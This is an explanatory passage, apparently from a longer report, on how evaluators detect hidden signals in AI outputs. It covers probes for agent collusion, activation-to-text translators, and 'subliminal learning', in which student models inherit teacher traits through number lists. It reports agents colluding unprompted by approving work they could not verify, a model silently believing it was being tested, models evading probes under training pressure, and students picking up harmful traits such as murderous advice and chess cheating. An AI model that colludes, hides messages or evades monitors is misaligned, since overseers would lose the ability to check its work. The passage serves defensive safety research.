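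The researchers had instructed the agents to collude and to agree on a signal, although the news report also describes the code as spontaneous. Only the colluders had secret instructions in their prompts, so the probes may detect that an agent has read such instructions, whether or not it is sending a message. Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions and gave all the agents the same final prompt, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on particular phrases. Their control probe can't resolve the problem because it compared honest agents only with each other. A useful additional control would be agents that read the secret instructions but refuse to follow them.

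The bets also suggest that the probes detected attempts to collude rather than successful messages. The partner's bets tended to rise with the count, with an average correlation of 0.42, but in several games they were unrelated to it or fell as it rose. The researchers kept these games because the agents were still trying to use their code.

A harder test used agents that nobody had told to collude. Pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a bug prevented them from sending enough of it to check properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent behaved collusively, for instance by approving work it couldn't verify. Only two of those rounds contained any written sign of collusion. The best of the five detection methods ranked a collusive round above an honest one 73% of the time, and three did no better than guessing. The researchers don't know whether the agents were colluding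 deliberately or showing poor judgement. If it was poor judgement, a probe trained on deliberate deception would be unlikely to detect it.

### Translating activity into text

Anthropic writes that models like Claude "talk in words but think in numbers". A probe can detect in those numbers only what it was trained to detect, so an evaluator who doesn't know what to look for would prefer a readable description of what the model is representing.

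In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a translator from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information about the activation. Researchers don't have to label examples of deception or specify which thoughts to look for.

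Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The translations revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods. The translations might also reveal an intention to send a hidden message, although a general belief could be much easier to translate than the value of one hidden bit.

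Training doesn't explicitly reward the translator for being faithful or easy to understand. The arrangement also resembles CycleGAN, whose two networks developed a hidden signal between them. The translator's two copies could do the same, with descriptions carrying extra information for the second copy that a human reader would miss. One way to test for this would be to paraphrase the description and check whether the reconstruction gets worse. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training, and that AI agents using them were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

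The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that lists concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Its lists can include spurious words, partly because the original method averages over many positions in a text, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards much of this noise and more reliably shows the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning. This version could help with the earlier example of a model that multiplies two numbers while writing a soup recipe. If the lens showed partial products while the model wrote about onions, the evaluator would know that the model was calculating, but not whether the recipe stored any of the calculation.

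Both tools can mislead, so an evaluator should check a suspicious result from either one with other methods, as the researchers did with Claude Opus 4.6.

### When internal checks can fail

All these methods require access to the model's activations. The developer and anyone running an open-weight model have this access, but a customer who receives only text does not. An evaluator who has the weights and the complete transcript can usually recompute the activations by running the text through the model again. But if the transcript omits the system prompt, the recomputed activations may not reflect the instruction that explains the model's behaviour.

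Getting labelled examples to train a probe is another obstacle. Westphal and colleagues knew the secrets, and Rose and colleagues knew which agents they had told to collude. An evaluator investigating an unfamiliar model has no such knowledge, and planted examples may differ from anything the model does unprompted. The best available test is to train a probe on some kinds of hiding and try it on others, including at least one that nobody instructed the model to use.

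A negative result is weak evidence even after such a test. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that studying a model's internals can demonstrate misalignment but thinks failing to find it "tells us little". Many of these tools, including probes that use a weighted sum of activations, are based on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. A model could represent the same concept in a more complicated way, which a simple probe would miss. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

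Ordinary fine-tuning may shift a model's activations enough that a probe built for the previous version needs retesting. Penalising the model during training whenever the probe flags it creates a more serious problem. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer hiding information or by hiding it in a form the probe can't detect, and the penalty alone doesn't favour the first. Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that specially designed training might let a model evade their probes.

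Telling agents that they were being evaluated had a small effect in the Oxford study. They still colluded, and the method based on the highest probe score ranked collusive runs above honest ones 83% of the time on new tasks, compared with 86% when agents weren't told. But those agents had not been trained against the probe. A developer who wants to use probes in training should therefore reserve some only for checking the finished model.

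## Judging AI outputs that will train other models

Developers also use model outputs as training data, which creates a risk even when no one has hidden a message in them. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues from Anthropic, Truthful AI and UC Berkeley reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. They called this *subliminal learning*, and Nature published a version of the study in April 2026.

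### Learning to like owls from lists of numbers

The basic experiment uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for instance by telling it in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to love owls. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. Then they fine-tune the student on the remaining replies, without the owl instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

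When the teacher and student were both GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time (Nature Asia, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, 2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. Both groups had trained on numbers, so the difference came from the teacher's trait.

Traits also passed through code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, an IBM article that draws on an interview with Cloud, Brodsky reports that this happened even with examples the researchers had read and judged neutral.

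Teacher models also passed on harmful traits. The researchers fine-tuned some teachers to behave badly, had them write number sequences, and removed numbers with negative associations. Students trained on the remaining numbers still produced harmful answers. Students trained on a badly behaved teacher's maths solutions, which looked correct, also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one student's advice to a user who was fed up with their husband. Brodsky reports that students trained on similar data from well-behaved teachers did not give such answers.

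The original study covered fairly simple traits. Several of the same researchers tried more complicated ones in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), using open-weight Qwen models.

| Teacher's trait | Training data | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 44.1% correct | 26.6% after training on an ordinary model's answers |
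| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | 90,000 number sequences | French for 23.5% of such prompts | 0.0% for male names |
| Cheats at computer chess | 100,000 number sequences | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | At most 7.3% after training on control numbers |

The students in the last two rows learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone, which is all the letter-counting student had.

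### Why the same starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a mathematical result, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate in a convenient form. Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the parameters that the teacher and student both start with, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let *z*(θ) be the outputs that the student learns to copy, such as the probabilities of different numbers. The trait changes these outputs by

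*z*(θ<sub>0</sub> + Δ) − *z*(θ<sub>0</sub>) ≈ *J*Δ,

where *J* records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. A small training step towards the teacher's outputs then changes the student's parameters by

δ = η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

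Δ<sup>T</sup>δ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, and it points at least partly towards the teacher whenever the trait has affected the outputs. This holds whatever the outputs are about.

For example, a model might have two parameters, *a* and *b*, where its liking for owls is *a* and its tendency to write the number 7 is *a* + *b*. Training one copy of the model, the teacher, to love owls raises *a* by 1, so it also writes more 7s. A second copy, the student, is then trained only on the extra 7s. Raising either parameter helps reproduce them, so training raises each by 0.5. The student now writes 7 as often as the teacher and has acquired half of the teacher's added liking for owls.

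In a different model, the tendency to write 7 might be *b* − *a*. Training on the same numbers would then raise *b* and lower *a*, so this student would like owls less. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for larger networks in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The shared starting parameters guarantee that the student moves in the right direction.

The proof covers only a small step from the shared starting point, while real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect persists. They used a small network with one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise handwritten digits, and trained the student only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student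 still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

At 78% of the training steps, copying the spare outputs also pushed the student slightly towards recognising digits. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.0075. But when Kitkana and Arora removed this push from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still copied the spare outputs as well as before. The student's ability to recognise digits had therefore come entirely from a bias too small to notice in any one step.

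The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had the student copy only the teacher's answers about digits. In a small standard network, the student made the same mistake about 41% as often as the teacher. In two networks designed for images, the student hardly made the mistake, although it had started from the same parameters as the teacher.

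Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the base models differed. Data from GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a Qwen2.5 model. Cloud told Brodsky that developers therefore need to worry only in a limited number of settings.

Later work makes using a different base model less reassuring. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between different base models. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that some deliberately biased datasets work across model families and concludes that developers can't rely on checking the data alone. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that such datasets often keep faint traces of the trait's meaning, which could explain how they affect unrelated models. A different base model therefore protects well against signals peculiar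 to one model, but not against a slant that any model could learn.

### The steering-vector explanation

The theorem doesn't explain how numbers can pass on something as specific as a love of cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute most of the effect to a *steering vector*, a direction in a model's activations that shifts its behaviour when researchers add it. They measured the teacher's vector as

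*v*<sub>teacher</sub> = average of [*h*(trait prompt, *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*)],

where *h* stands for the activations and *x* for a request to continue a list of numbers. They measured the student's vector as the average change in its activations after fine-tuning, with the neutral prompt both times. The two vectors became steadily more alike as training went on. For students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

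Similar vectors could be a side effect, so the researchers also intervened on them. Adding the student's vector to the untrained model gave it the preference. Reversing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the trait. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, but left its instruction in place, the numbers passed on almost none of the trait.

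One explanation is that adding a vector to a model has several effects. A "cat" vector makes the model mention cats, but it also shifts the probabilities of numbers in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the shifted numbers. On this account, a student model that learns to imitate the numbers acquires the vector, and with it the liking for cats. Another model has different numerical quirks, so it would not learn the same vector from the same data. Consistent with this, adding OLMo's own trait vectors to OLMo, another open-weight model, made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written.

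This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between how well a vector could shift Qwen's preferences directly and how well the student learned the preference. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students didn't learn those preferences.

The explanation is convincing for simple preferences but incomplete. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect even for cats. The best single vector Dubiński and colleagues found for counting letters raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, while their strongest student reached 59.8%. Evaluators shouldn't assume that a trait is too complicated to transfer just because no simple prompt or vector can produce it.

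Researchers have also disagreed about how much the training method matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of only the few that LoRA adds. Feng and colleagues showed that full fine-tuning could also pass on the trait, but it needed far more data than a small adapter. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA adapter. More data strengthened transfer. So did penalties that kept the student close to its starting point, although developers might expect such cautious fine-tuning to protect a model.

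### How this differs from steganography

The teacher model that preferred owls was only continuing lists of numbers. Unlike a sender using steganography, it had no message to hide, and the student model didn't decode one. The models' shared starting parameters worked rather like a key, but nobody had to agree on it.

CycleGAN's networks also hid information unintentionally, but their training rewarded them for transmitting it, whereas nothing rewarded the owl-loving teacher for influencing the student. A model's outputs might therefore be unsafe as training data even if an evaluator established that the model has no intent to hide messages and cannot do so on request.

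People could exploit the effect, for example by publishing a useful dataset written by a model with a harmful trait. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research organisation FAR.AI, who reviewed the study for Nature, told Live Science he thought accidents were more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

### What to check before using the data

An evaluator can't certify a dataset by reading each item for its meaning. The researchers' filters had already removed everything that visibly referred to the trait, but a slight statistical bias remained, spread over thousands of harmless items. So the evaluator also has to find out where the data came from and how a model behaves after training on it.

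Records for a synthetic dataset should identify the model that generated it, that model's base, any later fine-tuning and the system prompt. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the generating model and its prompts affected the traits that synthetic data passed on. If the generating model (the teacher) shares a base with the model to be trained (the student), the evaluator should test the teacher for unwanted traits, even those that seem unrelated to the data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the teacher largely determined whether students' behavior improved or worsened, and the choice of data determined by how much.

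Having another model paraphrase the data doesn't rule out hidden signals, because the paraphraser becomes a teacher too. Blank and colleagues found the same steering-vector mechanism in datasets that a teacher had produced by paraphrasing.

The next step is to train a trial student on the data and compare it with a control student trained on similar data from a teacher without the suspected trait. This comparison can easily miss a trait if the test conditions are wrong. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. An evaluator should therefore test the student with the prompts used in training and those planned for real use.

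The results also depend on which questions the evaluator asks. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story. Traits that depend on a trigger are even harder to find. A test without female names would not have revealed that one of Dubiński's students had learned to answer some prompts in French. The training method also strongly affects transfer, so a trial with one method can't show that the data is safe to use with another, and the evaluator has to test the final model as well.

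### Finding a trait nobody thought to test

All these tests require some idea of what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method that doesn't. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several different datasets from one teacher. The teacher's trait should change the parameters in much the same way each time, while the skills involved vary from one dataset to another. If Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and *S* measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

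û = *S*<sup>−1</sup>Δ̄ / ‖*S*<sup>−1</sup>Δ̄‖.

In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose the change linked to mathematical skill averages 10 with a variance of 25, and the change linked to the trait averages 1 with a variance of 0.01. The skill gets a weight of 0.4 and the trait gets a weight of 100, even though the trait's average change is smaller.

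Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences using ten kinds of data, including lists of names and summaries of news stories. They estimated the direction from nine datasets and applied it to a student trained on the tenth. Removing the right amount of the change along that direction eliminated the preference without making the student worse at its task. A much larger adjustment made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, which could let an evaluator identify the trait.

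The method always returns some direction, even when the teacher has no unwanted trait, so someone still has to interpret the result. The tests covered only one seven-billion-parameter model with small LoRA adapters, and the teacher had the same trait instruction for every dataset. The method has not yet been tried on traits that appear only after a trigger.

Other methods need less training or none. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, introduce a "weight lens" that identified nearly every student's trait from that student's parameters alone. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a way to predict unwanted effects before any training by summarising a dataset as a pattern of activations and adding that pattern to the model while it answers test questions. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found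 that the parameter changes implied by a dataset correlate with the teacher's steering vector, which might also help with audits.

Developers may still want to use data after finding that it carries a trait. A proposed safeguard, *liminal training*, penalises a student for moving away from its original outputs early in training, then gradually relaxes the penalty. It had worked in small language models, but when Kitkana and Arora tried it on their digit network, the student still reached 49% accuracy, compared with 55% without it. The penalty slowed the transfer at first, but the student caught up as the penalty was relaxed. An evaluator who tested such a student early in training could easily conclude that the safeguard had worked.
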